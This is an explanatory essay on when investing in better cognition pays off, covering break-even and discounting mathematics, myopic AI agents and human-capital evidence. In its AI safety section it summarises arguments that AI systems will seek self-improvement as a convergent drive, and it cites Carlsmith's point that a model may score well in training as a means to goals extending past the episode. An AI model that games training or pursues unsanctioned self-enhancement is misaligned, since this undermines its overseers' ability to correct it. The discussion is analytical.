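# Amortization and the payoff from investing in better cognition

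## What does it mean to invest in better thinking?

Someone who tidies the same kind of spreadsheet every week can do it by hand or write a program to do it. Writing the program takes an afternoon, but it saves a few minutes every week for as long as the chore lasts. *Cognitive investment* means spending time, money or computation now on better models, algorithms, tools or hardware for later decisions. *Amortization*, a term from accounting, means spreading a one-time investment over all the later uses that benefit from it. In AI safety, these ideas bear on whether an AI system would have any reason to make itself more capable, and whether a system that cares only about the near future would have less reason to do so.

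A chart in the webcomic xkcd shows the longest time a person can spend speeding up a routine task before the effort takes more time than it saves over five years. *Is It Worth the Time?*, a page on the wiki explain xkcd, works through one entry. A weekly task comes up 260 times in five years, so saving one minute each time saves 260 minutes, a little over four hours. A program that saves that minute is worth writing if it takes less than four hours to write. The *break-even point* is the number of uses at which the total gain equals the initial investment. The time worth investing depends heavily on how often the task recurs. By the same chart, saving one minute justifies a full day of work on a daily task but only five minutes on a yearly one.

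This calculation is idealized because it treats an improvement as a one-time effort, when many improvements also need upkeep. In another xkcd strip, which plots what happens to people who automate a chore, coding turns into debugging and then into "ongoing development", until no time remains for the original task.

### One decision, or every later one

Investing in better thinking means improving the ability to make future decisions. A chess player who spends the winter studying endgames improves at every endgame still to come, whereas taking ten more minutes over a move improves only that move. In *Doing more with less*, Griffiths, Callaway and colleagues draw a related distinction between meta-reasoning, or deciding how to allocate computation, and meta-learning, or modelling the learning environment in order to learn better from it.

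Statisticians can state the difference exactly. Let X be a situation, δ a decision, and g(X, δ) the loss from taking that decision in that situation. One way to proceed is to search for the δ with the lowest loss each time a new X turns up. The amortized way is to look once for a rule that returns a good δ for any X. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, illustrate this with the function

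g(X, δ) = log[(3 − X)² + 100(δ − X²)² + 1].

Someone can find δ = 2.25 for X = 1.5 by searching numerically, but they would have to start over for X = 1.6. If they notice that δ appears only in the middle term, which vanishes when δ = X², they can calculate δ for any X without searching. People can seldom derive such a rule by hand for realistic problems, so statisticians train a neural network on simulated cases to approximate one. In the point-estimation work that Zammit-Mangion and colleagues review, training takes between a few minutes and a few hours, and the trained network is typically at least a hundred times faster than methods that run a new search for each case.

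The same contrast holds for language models. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) describes computation done while answering as un-amortized, because the model has to deliberate again for every query from every user. Better training data can instead move that work into the *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts and every copy of the model shares. The model can then give a short correct answer with little computation each time, because the heavy computation was already done in training.

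People do a task and get better at it through the same effort. Wojtowicz and Loewenstein (2023), in *Cognition*, compare a brain meeting a new task to an economy switching to war production. Both are slow and use a lot of resources at first, then become more efficient with practice. A beginner at Tetris relies on scarce general-purpose resources such as working memory, and with experience the work shifts to faster, specialized capacities such as perception. Players don't set aside separate effort for this shift, because playing the early games is also the investment. An agent may therefore get some improvement as a by-product of what it was going to do anyway, and later gains don't have to make up for any extra effort on that part.

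### Models, algorithms and hardware

A courier new to a city might spend a Sunday learning its streets and then save a few minutes on each delivery. This is an investment in a better model of the world, and there is a standard way to value it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) notes that formal models define the value of information as the difference between what the best decisions achieve with it and without it. Even accurate knowledge of a district where the courier never delivers has no value by this measure.

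One example of investing in a better algorithm comes from NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that measures about a million light spectra a day. The conventional way to estimate carbon dioxide from these spectra is to run a physics model and an optimization separately for each one, which takes an enormous amount of computing at this scale. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues point to neural networks as a less computationally demanding alternative. The investment is the simulation and training, which are done once, and the gain is the computing time saved on each spectrum.

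Hardware is the simplest of these. If a forecaster's nightly simulation takes two hours and a new processor halves that, the forecaster pays once and saves an hour every night. Bostrom adds that adopting a technology also requires learning to use it and fitting it in with whatever is already there, so the purchase price understates the full investment. But the processor will speed up nearly any calculation the forecaster runs, whereas the courier's knowledge is useless in another city.

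### Why the case for self-improvement needs a long future

The best-known argument that AI systems will make investments like these in themselves comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) calls self-improvement a "drive", meaning a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. The argument assumes little more than a system that has a goal, looks ahead, and picks the actions it expects to serve that goal. These actions can include changes to its own software or physical structure. Some changes would ruin the system, but others would make it more effective over its entire future, and "because they last forever" (Omohundro, 2008), they can bring huge benefits. The system will therefore be highly motivated to find and make the beneficial changes. In a talk from the same year, published as *AGI-08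 Talk* (2009), Omohundro applies this even to a robot that only plays chess, because a more efficient algorithm gives it "better performance forever".

The argument depends mostly on the word "forever". A chess robot that makes its search one per cent faster gains almost nothing in a single game. The total gain is large because it recurs in every later game and the robot, by assumption, cares about those games too. If the robot cared only about the current game, the speedup would be worth finding only if it saved more resources during that game than it took to find. Omohundro says in the talk that a self-improving system will want to rid itself of irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. But almost any one-time investment is small compared with gains that recur forever, so this condition rarely rules out an improvement.

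Bostrom adopts the core of the argument but qualifies it more. He lists cognitive enhancement among the *convergent instrumental values*, which many intelligent agents are likely to pursue because they help achieve almost any final goal. But intelligence and knowledge can take time, effort, storage and processing to acquire, so an agent may prefer to have less of them, and it may have reliable experts to ask instead. Some flaws in reasoning also don't need repair. A clever bookmaker can arrange bets that are certain to lose money for someone whose beliefs break the rules of probability, but this is little threat to a person who never bets. Bostrom thinks the case for enhancement is strongest for an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so shape the whole future. Such an agent has about as much to gain from later uses of its improved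 cognition as any agent could.

He illustrates the opposite extreme with the sea squirt. The larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then, having less need to process information, digests part of its own brain. According to Capitanio, Mercurio and colleagues (2026), in *Proteome analysis refines molecular processes underlying metamorphosis in the ascidian Ciona intestinalis*, the larva's central nervous system has fewer than 100 neurons. Most of them do disappear, but the animal then builds an adult nervous system, partly from larval cells that were not neurons before. The "cerebral ganglion" that Bostrom says the larva digests is an adult organ, as *Transcription Factors of the bHLH Family Delineate Vertebrate Landmarks* makes clear, and the settled adult still responds to light. The example still supports the narrower point that machinery for finding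 a rock has no further use once the rock is found. Natural selection produced this change over many generations, without any larva weighing it up.

Bostrom's remaining exception is a very high discount rate, which strongly discourages investment. He lists it in a footnote among the reasons a "singleton", a superintelligence with no serious rivals, might decline to develop some technology. The remark concerns technology in general, but it also applies to an agent's own thinking because he counts more efficient algorithms as technology.

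### The short-horizon argument

An agent's *horizon* is how far into the future it cares about outcomes. Its *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. A high discount rate means a low discount factor. If R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on are the payoffs at successive steps and γ is the discount factor, the agent tries to maximize R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … up to its horizon. A payoff ten steps away keeps about 90 per cent of its weight if γ is 0.99, but only about 35 per cent if γ is 0.9.

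Discounting makes a project less attractive the longer the delay between investment and return. It shrinks distant investments along with distant gains, so it doesn't rule out a project just because the project is far in the future. Bostrom makes this point about an agent sending out space probes a hundred million years from now. The present value of what a probe would bring back is tiny, but so is the present value of the resources needed to send it.

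A *myopic agent* gives no weight to outcomes beyond a short time limit. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, describes the extreme case as an agent that considers only how best to answer the question in front of it, and suggests that such an agent might have no instrumental incentives. Koen Holtman defines a precise version in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021). His short time horizon agent acts indefinitely but plans only N steps ahead at each step, so it never invests in new capabilities whose benefits would take more than N steps to arrive. Holtman considers this a safety feature because the agent's overseers have fewer long-term schemes to watch for. He also notes that human opponents could exploit this short-sightedness in a fight with the agent.

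Holtman's claim is limited to investments that pay off too late. A more general argument, that agents with short horizons have little reason to improve themselves at all, needs further premises:

1. Improving a model, an algorithm or a piece of hardware has a cost, and the agent has to pay it before the improvement is of any use.
2. The gain from each use is small relative to that cost, so the improvement needs many later uses to break even.
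3. An agent with a short horizon gives no weight to uses that fall beyond it.
4. Too few uses fall within a short horizon for the improvement to break even.
5. An agent has reason to invest in itself only if the gains it gives weight to exceed the cost.

Therefore an agent with a short horizon has little reason to improve itself.

The third premise is close to a definition. The others are claims about the world, and some already look shaky. The Tetris player is a problem for the first, because part of the player's improvement took no investment. The fourth moves from a claim about time to one about number of uses, but the two need not go together. The carbon satellite makes its million measurements in a single day, so an agent that cared only about today could still spread an investment over a million uses.

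The fifth premise leaves out agents that want knowledge for its own sake, which do not need to recoup the resources they invest in it. Even where the premise holds, an agent may have a reason to do something and not do it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises this objection to Bostrom's thesis, which he divides into the claim that certain things would help agents reach their goals and the claim that agents will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it because he values other things as well. He is criticizing the argument that AI systems will seek power, but the objection also applies to self-improvement. A long-lived agent may have every reason to improve its algorithms and still leave them alone, while a short-sighted one may improve them out of a habit acquired in training.

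### The agent, the training process and the developer

The argument's conclusion is about what an agent has reason to do. Whether the agent gets better is a separate question, because two other parties can also invest in the agent's thinking.

The agent invests by acting, for instance when it writes itself a tool or uses part of a task to work out a better method. This is the only one of the three cases in which the agent's own horizon directly determines whether the investment is worthwhile.

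The training process differs in that it has no goals of its own. During training, a model attempts a task in *episodes*, each a bounded run that ends with a score, called the *reward*. The training method then adjusts the weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. This reinforces whatever scored well, including better ways of thinking, even if the model has no interest in improving.

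The time span over which training scores a model, called the episode, can also differ from the time span its goals cover. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a very wide range of goals extending past the episode are compatible with high reward within it, because a model with such a goal may do well in training as a means to something later. Conversely, repeated retraining can lead a system that chooses myopically to act like a far-sighted one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a recommender system that picks each video myopically, using predictions of how long the user's whole session will last. Those predictions depend on what the system will recommend next. If the developer keeps deploying the system and retraining it on the results, each round improves on the last, and in a simple version of this set-up the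 system's policy converges on the one a far-sighted planner would choose.

The developer, finally, is whoever pays for the training and then puts the model to use, which is called *deployment*. Often this means running many copies that serve many people. Training BLOOM, an open language model, took an estimated 433 megawatt-hours, which Zammit-Mangion and colleagues equate to a year's consumption by 72 Australian households. A single response from the finished model uses far less energy than boiling the water for a cup of tea. The developer can spread the energy used in training over every response the model will ever give, whatever the model's own goals are. Developers can also see how the model is used. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* proposes finding the patterns on which a deployed model repeatedly uses computation and improving the training data for those patterns.

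The software developer McQuaid (2026) says the xkcd chart works best when the person who automates a task is also the one who saves the time. With AI systems, these are often different people or organizations, and the developer also has some control over the agent's time horizon. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith considers it plausible that there will be demand for non-myopic agents.

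## How many uses does an improvement need to pay for itself?

Suppose a program takes 100 hours to write and saves two hours each time someone uses it. Whether it is worth writing depends on how often the task comes up again and how much the programmer cares about later savings. The short-horizon argument assumes that each use recovers only a little of the time spent on the improvement and that few uses fall within a short horizon, so its strength depends on these numbers.

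### The break-even calculation

Let C be the investment in an improvement, g the gain from each use, and N the number of later uses. The total gain is gN, which equals C when N = C/g. For the program, this is 100/2, or 50 uses. Only the ratio C/g matters, so a keyboard shortcut that takes ten minutes to set up and saves twelve seconds per use also needs 50 uses to break even.

The gain from an improvement is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Someone who keeps doing the chore by hand will get faster at it, much as the Tetris player does. If practice alone would soon have cut an hour from the chore, the program saves only one more hour per use and needs about 100 uses to break even.

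Now let the agent discount. Let β be the discount factor per use, and let the first gain come one step after the investment. The agent values that gain at gβ, the next at gβ², and so on, so N uses are worth

S = g(β + β² + … + β^N).

Multiplying both sides by β and subtracting the result from S cancels every term except the first and last. This leaves S(1 − β) = gβ(1 − β^N), and therefore

S = gβ(1 − β^N)/(1 − β).

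With β = 0.99, the first 50 uses of the program are worth about 78 hours to the agent instead of 100, and the investment breaks even at the 70th use. With β = 0.98, it never breaks even, because as N grows, β^N shrinks towards zero and the total approaches gβ/(1 − β) = 2 × 49 = 98 hours, which is less than the 100 hours invested.

Such a small change in β matters this much because the program was already a slow investment. An improvement can pay for itself only if β is greater than C/(C + g), which is about 0.9804 for the program. An improvement that would recover its cost in five undiscounted uses needs a β above 0.83, while one that would take 500 uses needs a β above 0.998. Heavy discounting therefore rules out slow investments but not quick ones. An agent with β = 0.9 would turn down the program but still accept any improvement that cost less than nine times its gain per use, provided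 that enough uses followed.

The same formula covers an agent that doesn't discount but is unsure how long the work will last. If the chore has a 2 per cent chance of disappearing for good before each use, the expected number of uses is 49, and the expected saving is again 98 hours.

### Delay, decay, upkeep and relevance

Improvements rarely work from the first day. If d opportunities pass before the program is ready, an agent that discounts future gains multiplies all the program's gains by β^d. With β = 0.99 and a delay of 30 steps, the program needs 115 uses after it starts working to recover the investment, compared with 70 without the delay. With a delay of 68 steps or more, it never recovers the investment, however long it runs. An agent that doesn't discount can also lose from a delay if its opportunities are limited. Someone with 60 chores left who does the first 20 before the program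 is ready has only 40 on which to recover the investment.

Decay has the same mathematical form as discounting. If an improvement that works at one use has a probability s of still working at the next, the expected gain at the kth use is gβ^k s^k, so βs replaces β in the formula. The program would recover the time invested in it if either β or s were 0.99 and the other were 1. If both are 0.99, their product is 0.9801, and the total gain is about 98.5 hours, slightly less than the time invested.

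But discounting comes from the agent, whereas decay comes from the improvement and its surroundings, so decay affects even a perfectly patient agent. Omohundro's case for self-improvement relies on changes that "last forever". If each use carries a 2 per cent risk of making the program obsolete, an agent that doesn't discount at all still expects to save only 98 hours. Economists treat human knowledge similarly. Rosen (1975), in *Measuring the Obsolescence of Knowledge*, describes learning as acquiring a capital good and sets out a method for estimating how fast knowledge and skills depreciate and become obsolete.

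Upkeep reduces the gain from each use. If every use of the program needs half an hour of checking and repair, the net gain is an hour and a half, and the break-even point rises from 50 uses to 67. If upkeep takes two hours or more per use, the program never breaks even. Some upkeep, like an annual licence fee, is due on a schedule regardless of use, so its cost per use is highest for tools that are seldom used.

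Finally, the program may fit only some chores. If it fits one in four, the person has to expect 200 chores to get 50 uses.

### The effective number of uses

These adjustments fit into one quantity. The *effective number of uses* is the sum of the later uses after weighting each by its stakes, its relevance, the agent's discounting and the chance that the improvement still works. For the kth use, let w be its stakes compared with an ordinary use, r its relevance, D the discount and p the chance that the improvement still works. Then

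N_eff = Σ w_k r_k D_k p_k,

and the investment is worthwhile if gN_eff is greater than C plus the discounted cost of any upkeep.

Suppose the person deciding whether to write the program expects 40 routine reports this year, one large audit at year's end, and 100 more reports next year in a format that may change. The program would save 20 hours on the audit, ten times what it would save on a routine report.

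| Later uses | Number | Stakes | Relevance | Discount | Chance it still works | Effective uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's reports | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 38 |
| Year-end audit | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| Next year's reports | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |

The 141 uses count as about 65, worth some 130 hours, so the program is worth the 100 hours it takes. It would not be worthwhile if upkeep took another 40 hours. Nor would it be worthwhile for someone who gave no weight to next year, because this year's uses count as only about 45. The table multiplies averages, so it overstates the savings if the program tends to break on the largest jobs.

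### More uses justify a larger investment

So far the improvement has had a fixed price, and the only choice was whether to pay it. Usually the agent can also decide how much to spend. A simple way to model this is to let an investment of x hours save a√x hours per use, so that each extra hour helps less than the one before. The net payoff from N uses is

Na√x − x.

The net payoff is greatest at the x where one more hour of investment saves exactly one hour across all uses. Setting the derivative Na/(2√x) − 1 to zero gives x = (Na/2)² and a net payoff of N²a²/4. Doubling the number of uses therefore quadruples both the best investment and the net payoff.

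With a = 0.2, an investment of 100 hours saves two hours per use, as in the original example. At 50 uses, that investment only breaks even, while a cruder 25-hour program saves one hour per use, for a net saving of 25 hours. So a project that breaks even isn't necessarily the best one available. At 100 uses, the 100-hour program is the best choice and saves a net 100 hours. At ten uses, the best investment is a single hour, which saves two hours in total. In this model, an agent that expects few uses therefore still invests, but very little.

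The exact factor of four comes from the square root, but the payoff grows at least in proportion to the number of uses under much more general conditions. Someone who expects twice as many uses can keep the old plan, which doubles the total savings for the same investment, and revising the plan may increase the payoff further. The square root also puts no limit on the savings per use, whereas a real program can't save more time than the chore takes by hand. If the chore takes three hours, the best investment reaches that limit at 150 uses, and going from 150 uses to 300 then triples the payoff instead of quadrupling it.

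Economists have found this pattern in knowledge that people acquire once and use repeatedly. Stiglitz (2000) writes in *The Contributions of the Economics of Information to Twentieth Century Economics* that the benefits of information increase with the scale of its use, while the cost of acquiring it is fixed. Rosen (1983) applies the point to skills in *Specialization and Human Capital*. Learning a skill is largely a fixed cost, so the return is higher the more intensively a person uses it.

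*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) works out how a person would divide limited time between learning a task and doing it. If productivity is proportional to the time spent learning raised to a power k, the best plan spends a share k/(1 + k) of the total time T on learning, and output is proportional to T^(1+k). When k is one half, learning takes a third of the time, and doubling the total time multiplies output by about 2.8. The paper's example is a surgeon, who outperforms a doctor who operates occasionally, partly through practice and partly because a specialist has more reason to invest in surgical knowledge.

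The economist Kenneth Arrow reached the same power with money in place of time in *The Demand for Information and the Distribution of Income* (1986). In his model, investors can buy information about which securities will pay off before they choose a portfolio. The information is worth more to investors with more to invest, but its price is the same for everyone. The best plan devotes a third of the investor's wealth to information, counting what the investor already knows as part of that wealth. Expected final wealth then rises as the 3/2 power of initial wealth, so an investor who starts with four times as much can expect to end up with eight times as much. The power is 3/2 here, rather than 2 as in the square-root model, because these investors buy information out of the same wealth that they hope to multiply. If they can't buy information, final wealth is proportional to initial wealth.

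An effect this large implies that someone with 100 times as much to invest earns ten times the rate of return, which Arrow called not credible. He suggested that information may cost rich people more because their time is more expensive, and that research can remove only part of the uncertainty. Both reservations apply to cognitive investment in general, and they weaken the advantage of scale without reversing it.

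If an agent can also choose how many times to use an improvement, that choice and the choice of how much to invest reinforce each other. *Informational Economies of Scale* (Wilson, 1975) examines firms that can buy information about technology. Better information justifies operating at a larger scale, which in turn justifies buying better information. In Wilson's examples, the best scale therefore has no upper bound, even though physical production has no economies of scale. The square-root model behaves the same way. If each additional use takes an hour to arrange and a = 0.2, the net payoff becomes 0.01N² − N hours. This is negative below 100 uses, reaches 200 hours at 200 uses and 1,200 hours at 400, and keeps rising.

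Something outside this arithmetic has to stop the expansion. One limit is the amount of work available, which Adam Smith called the extent of the market. Becker and Murphy think the cost of coordinating specialists usually stops the expansion sooner. If every paediatrician in a city treated a single disease, each would know more about that disease, but parents who didn't know what was wrong with their child would have to visit several.

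### A little information can be worth nothing

The square-root model makes the strong assumption that the first minute of investment is always the most productive. For information, the opposite can be true. In 1984 Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of a small amount of information is zero. If larger amounts are worth something, the returns must increase over some range before they can diminish.

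Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why a little information can be worthless when choosing among a few options. Suppose a driver is 70 per cent sure that the coast road is quicker than the motorway. A faint hint might change that to 65 or 75 per cent, but the driver would take the coast road either way, so the hint is worth nothing. Information has value only if it could push the figure below 50 per cent.

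The result also holds for many choices that vary smoothly, such as how much stock to order, but for a different reason. The shopkeeper's order is already the best one given what they believe, and a payoff curve is almost flat near its peak, so a small change in the right direction gains almost nothing. Suppose the shopkeeper wants to match an unknown quantity and loses the square of the error. Let z be the strength of a signal about that quantity, relative to the noise in the signal. If the quantity and the noise each follow a standard normal distribution, the signal provides a fraction z²/(1 + z²) of the gain from perfect knowledge. That fraction is about 1 per cent at a strength of 0.1, about 4 per cent at 0.2, and half at 1.

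This changes what an agent with few uses should do. If perfect knowledge would save four hours per use and each unit of signal strength takes 50 hours of study, then below 25 uses, any amount of study takes more time than it saves. At 25 uses, 50 hours of study exactly breaks even, and beyond that point the best plan is to study for more than 50 hours. The best investment therefore jumps from zero to 50 hours at 25 uses, whereas in the square-root model it grows smoothly from the first use. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, say the theorem implies that people won't buy small quantities of information, that their demand for it will jump as its price falls, and that they will tend to specialize in producing it.

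Researchers disagree about how common such cases are. Chade and Schlee extend the theorem beyond the finite problems that Radner and Stiglitz considered, but they describe its conditions as strong. The choice has to respond smoothly to beliefs, and the information must not improve too quickly from zero. The second condition fails if the shopkeeper buys independent observations at a constant price each. In the same stock-ordering problem, n observations achieve n/(1 + n) of the value of perfect knowledge, so the early ones are the most valuable. Chade and Schlee find this way of measuring information reasonable for a consumer learning about a product's quality, but less so for a firm learning about demand. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte (2007) give a condition on the source of information alone that guarantees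 the zero, whatever the decision maker's preferences.

Signal strength and number of observations are two ways of measuring the same thing, but Chade and Schlee show that switching between them doesn't resolve the issue, because it changes the cost curve along with the value curve. In the example, a signal of strength z is equivalent to z² observations. At fifty hours per unit of strength, the first observations therefore take many hours each and later ones take few. The question is how the time required rises with the amount learned.

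Whitmeyer's own answer is more optimistic. He measures information by how much it is expected to change beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. He also lets the decision maker choose the most useful information of each amount. The marginal value of the first small amount of information is then always positive. The driver who can't use a faint hint could instead take a 1 per cent chance of learning for certain which road is quicker, which is worth 1 per cent as much as being sure to learn it. If an adversary instead chooses the least useful information of each amount, the marginal value of the first small amount is almost always zero again.

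So the effect of a short horizon depends on which improvements are available to the agent. Some are divisible, like chess practice, where an hour helps a little and two hours help a little more. Others are lumpy, like writing a program, since half a program usually saves no time. A short horizon reduces investment in divisible improvements and can eliminate investment in lumpy ones.

### Does an improvement need many uses, or a long time?

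The short-horizon argument rests on the assumption that an improvement must be used many times to be worthwhile. The 100-hour program does need many uses, because each one saves only two hours, but other improvements need only one, since C/g can be less than one. Investors in Arrow's model choose a portfolio only once, yet those with more to invest buy more information, because its benefit grows with the amount at stake. If research costs $2,000 and raises the return by one percentage point, it loses money on a portfolio of $10,000 and earns a profit of $8,000 on one of $1 million. Looking back on his theory of how people search for low prices, Stigler (1984) writes that a buyer will search more either if he spends more on the good or if he is "a regular patron" of the market instead of a tourist.

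A single large use and many small ones are interchangeable in the formula, but the single use is riskier. If the important decision has only a 10 per cent chance of arising, it counts for only a tenth as much. Preparing in advance also has to be better than waiting for the decision and then thinking hard about it. It often is when the decision has to be quick, as in an emergency operation, but often isn't when there is plenty of time to deliberate.

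The other weak point is the assumption that a short time allows only a few uses. If the agent uses the improvement λ times a day on average and cares about the next T days, the number of uses that count is λT. Fifty uses take 50 years for an annual chore, just under a year for a weekly one, and three minutes at a thousand uses an hour. The carbon satellite reaches fifty even faster. Even within one long task, an agent can use the same improvement many times.

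Discounting over time has to be converted in the same way. An agent that discounts each day's delay by a factor of 0.98 never recovers the 100 hours if one person uses the program once a day. If a hundred people each use it once a day and the agent counts all their savings, the same daily discount becomes a factor of about 0.9998 per use. The investment then breaks even at the 51st use, about half a day after the program starts working.

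However often an improvement would be used, it has to be finished before the horizon ends to be worth anything. If the 100 hours of programming must be done one after another, the program is ready on the fifth day, and an agent that cares only about today gains nothing from it. If twenty programmers can split the work evenly, they finish in five hours, which leaves nineteen hours of the day for using it. If the horizon is T days, building takes b days, and the program is then used λ times a day, the number of uses that count is λ(T − b), or zero if b is longer than T.

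It also matters whether an improvement wears out with time or with use. A map goes out of date at the same speed however often its owner consults it, so frequent use gets more out of it before it fails. A saw blade gets blunter with each cut, so cutting faster only means replacing it sooner. A long horizon also doesn't guarantee many uses. An agent that cares about the next hundred years but does a chore once a decade will do it only ten times, so a program that takes 100 hours to write and saves two hours per use would save only 20 hours.

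## Do people and animals invest less in learning when they have less time to use it?

A surgeon who learns a technique at 35 can use it for thirty years, while one who learns it at 64 may retire within a year or two. Economists call such skills *human capital* because people invest in them and then earn a return, as they would on a machine. Human capital theory applies the short-horizon argument to humans, predicting that people will acquire less human capital when they expect less time to use it.

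### Why training comes early in life

The economist Gary Becker helped develop this view of skill as an investment in the early 1960s. It explains why earnings rise over a career: people spend part of their early years learning instead of earning, and collect the return later. Ben-Porath (1967) argued in *The Production of Human Capital and the Life Cycle of Earnings* that young people do most of this investing mainly because they have more time to collect the return.

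Ben-Porath's model works out how much a person invests at each age. Suppose one more unit of skill raises earnings by a dollars a year, the interest rate is r, skill deteriorates at a rate δ, and retirement comes at age T. At age t, the extra unit is worth

P(t) = a[1 − e^(−(r + δ)(T − t))]/(r + δ).

The rates of interest and deterioration add together here, much as discounting and decay multiplied in the break-even formula. If they total 5 per cent a year and retirement is at 65, a skill that earns $1,000 a year is worth about $17,900 at age 20, $14,300 at 40 and $4,400 at 60. Most of the fall comes when retirement is close. Between 20 and 40, the remaining career shrinks by 44 per cent but the value of the skill falls by only 20 per cent, because earnings in the distant years added little to its value at 20.

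People in the model keep learning until one more unit of skill costs as much as it is worth. The cost of each unit rises with the amount they learn in a year, but the first small amount costs almost nothing, so they keep learning a little until retirement. Early in life they may want to learn more than full-time study allows, so they study full time and earn nothing. Investment depends on how far ahead the person deciding looks, and parents make many of the early decisions. Ben-Porath points out that parents who counted only the years a child lives at home would invest less and send the child to work sooner.

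People study more when they are young, which fits the model but also fits other explanations. Young people may study more because they learn faster, because they would earn little by working instead, or because the law requires them to attend school. A better test would compare people of the same age who expect to have different amounts of time to use what they learn.

### Huntington disease as a natural experiment

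Huntington disease is an inherited disorder that gradually destroys control of movement and, later, the ability to think. People typically live for about 20 years after symptoms begin. Each child of an affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation, and every carrier who lives long enough develops the disease. Siblings therefore have the same odds at birth, and chance determines which of them will have a short working life. They learn whether they are carriers from a genetic test or when symptoms appear.

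Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, used a study of affected families to see how people respond to this news. It covered 1,380 people with symptoms, 241 carriers without symptoms, 524 untested people at 50 per cent risk and 131 people who had tested negative for the mutation. About 450 of these people also answered survey questions about job training.

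One comparison includes only people who took the test before they were 30. The 114 carriers had no symptoms until at least 35, so until then they differed from the 36 non-carriers in what they knew from the test but not in their symptoms. On average, the carriers completed 14.1 years of schooling and the non-carriers 15.1. Among the carriers, 36 per cent finished a bachelor's degree, compared with 66 per cent of the non-carriers. After adjusting for age, sex, race and country, the gap in degree completion is still about 30 percentage points.

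Few people at risk choose to take the test, so Oster and colleagues also compared people whose symptoms began at different ages. The 74 people whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people who reached 30 without symptoms, and 33 points less likely to finish a degree. The 123 people whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 had started college at the usual rate, since they did not yet know they would get sick, but were 14 points less likely to finish.

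People who developed symptoms earlier were also less likely to have done job training. Those whose symptoms began between ages 20 and 30 were 27 percentage points less likely to have trained for promotion or advancement than those without symptoms by 40. For those whose symptoms began between 31 and 40, the gap was 12.5 percentage points. These estimates come from only 235 people, and 14 per cent of those aged 35 to 60 in the survey had ever done such training, so the exact size of the first gap is somewhat uncertain.

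Education and training raise earnings less for carriers whose symptoms come early, by about as much as one would expect. Oster and colleagues estimate that a degree adds about $330,000 to the lifetime earnings of a person without the mutation and $153,000 to those of such a carrier, both valued at age 25. A training course adds about $17,700 and $7,000, respectively.

Yet about 10 per cent of the people with the earliest symptoms finished college, though they could expect almost no healthy working years in which to use the degree. Some may have done so because they enjoy studying. Job training, which few people do for pleasure, fell to zero in the group with the shortest horizon. The effect also levelled off at longer horizons, as Ben-Porath's formula implies, and going from 10 to 30 years of healthy life made fairly little difference to education.

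### Could something other than the horizon explain the gap?

The disease itself might make studying harder. Symptoms do not explain the difference between the two tested groups, because neither had any. For the comparison by the age at which symptoms began, Oster and colleagues found only slight declines in two sets of cognitive test scores in the first few years, while physical symptoms grew much worse. People with early symptoms were also no less likely to do other kinds of job training, such as courses their employer required. If they had been too ill to train, or had stopped making an effort at work, they should have done less of this training too.

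Bad news can also cause depression. Reports of depression rose in the year when symptoms appeared but returned to their previous level by the second year. Overall, about 50 per cent of people with the disease reported depression, similar to the study's controls. Mood may still have had some effect, though a shorter life from any other cause would presumably affect mood too.

Selection is harder to rule out. The researchers recruited people mostly at doctors' visits or through relatives, and carriers who volunteer may differ from non-carriers who volunteer. If so, the groups should have differed before the test, but they were about equally likely to have finished high school. Carriers and non-carriers who took the test between 35 and 45, too late for it to affect college, also had similar educations. Comparisons within families showed a similar gap in degrees, of 34 percentage points. Selection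 is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but 36 non-carriers are too few to estimate its size precisely, and people who seek out a test may be the most inclined to plan around the result.

### How strongly do people respond?

Economists measure such responses as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. The 2012 working paper gives an elasticity of about 0.40 for finishing college, so a 10 per cent longer healthy life expectancy goes with about 4 per cent more people finishing. The published version, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), gives around 1.0.

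The published figure is for attending college, and the earlier one is for completing it. The working paper gets 0.40 when it uses the timing of symptoms and 0.89 when it compares test results. It prefers the first because people who find out through symptoms are more like the general population. The elasticity also depends on how the horizon is measured. *Longevity, Education, and Income* (Bleakley 2018) takes two elasticities from the published paper, 0.7 with respect to life expectancy and 1.3 with respect to the discounted lifetime return on education. The second is probably larger because discounting gives little weight to the late years lost to the disease, so the same fall in education corresponds to a smaller percentage loss in the return.

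All of these are well below 2, the elasticity in the square-root model, where the best investment rises with the square of the number of uses.

*Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments* (Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney, 2009) examined whether girls in Sri Lanka got more education when they could expect to live longer. Between 1946 and 1953, new medicines such as antibiotics and a set of health policies cut maternal mortality there by about 70 per cent. The study compared girls with boys, and districts where maternal mortality fell a lot with districts where it fell less. Boys are a useful comparison because they also benefited from any general improvement in schools and from having mothers who survived, but had no risk of dying in childbirth themselves. The fall in maternal mortality raised the life expectancy of 15-year-old girls by 4.1 per cent, and their years of education rose by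 4.0 per cent, an elasticity of about 1.

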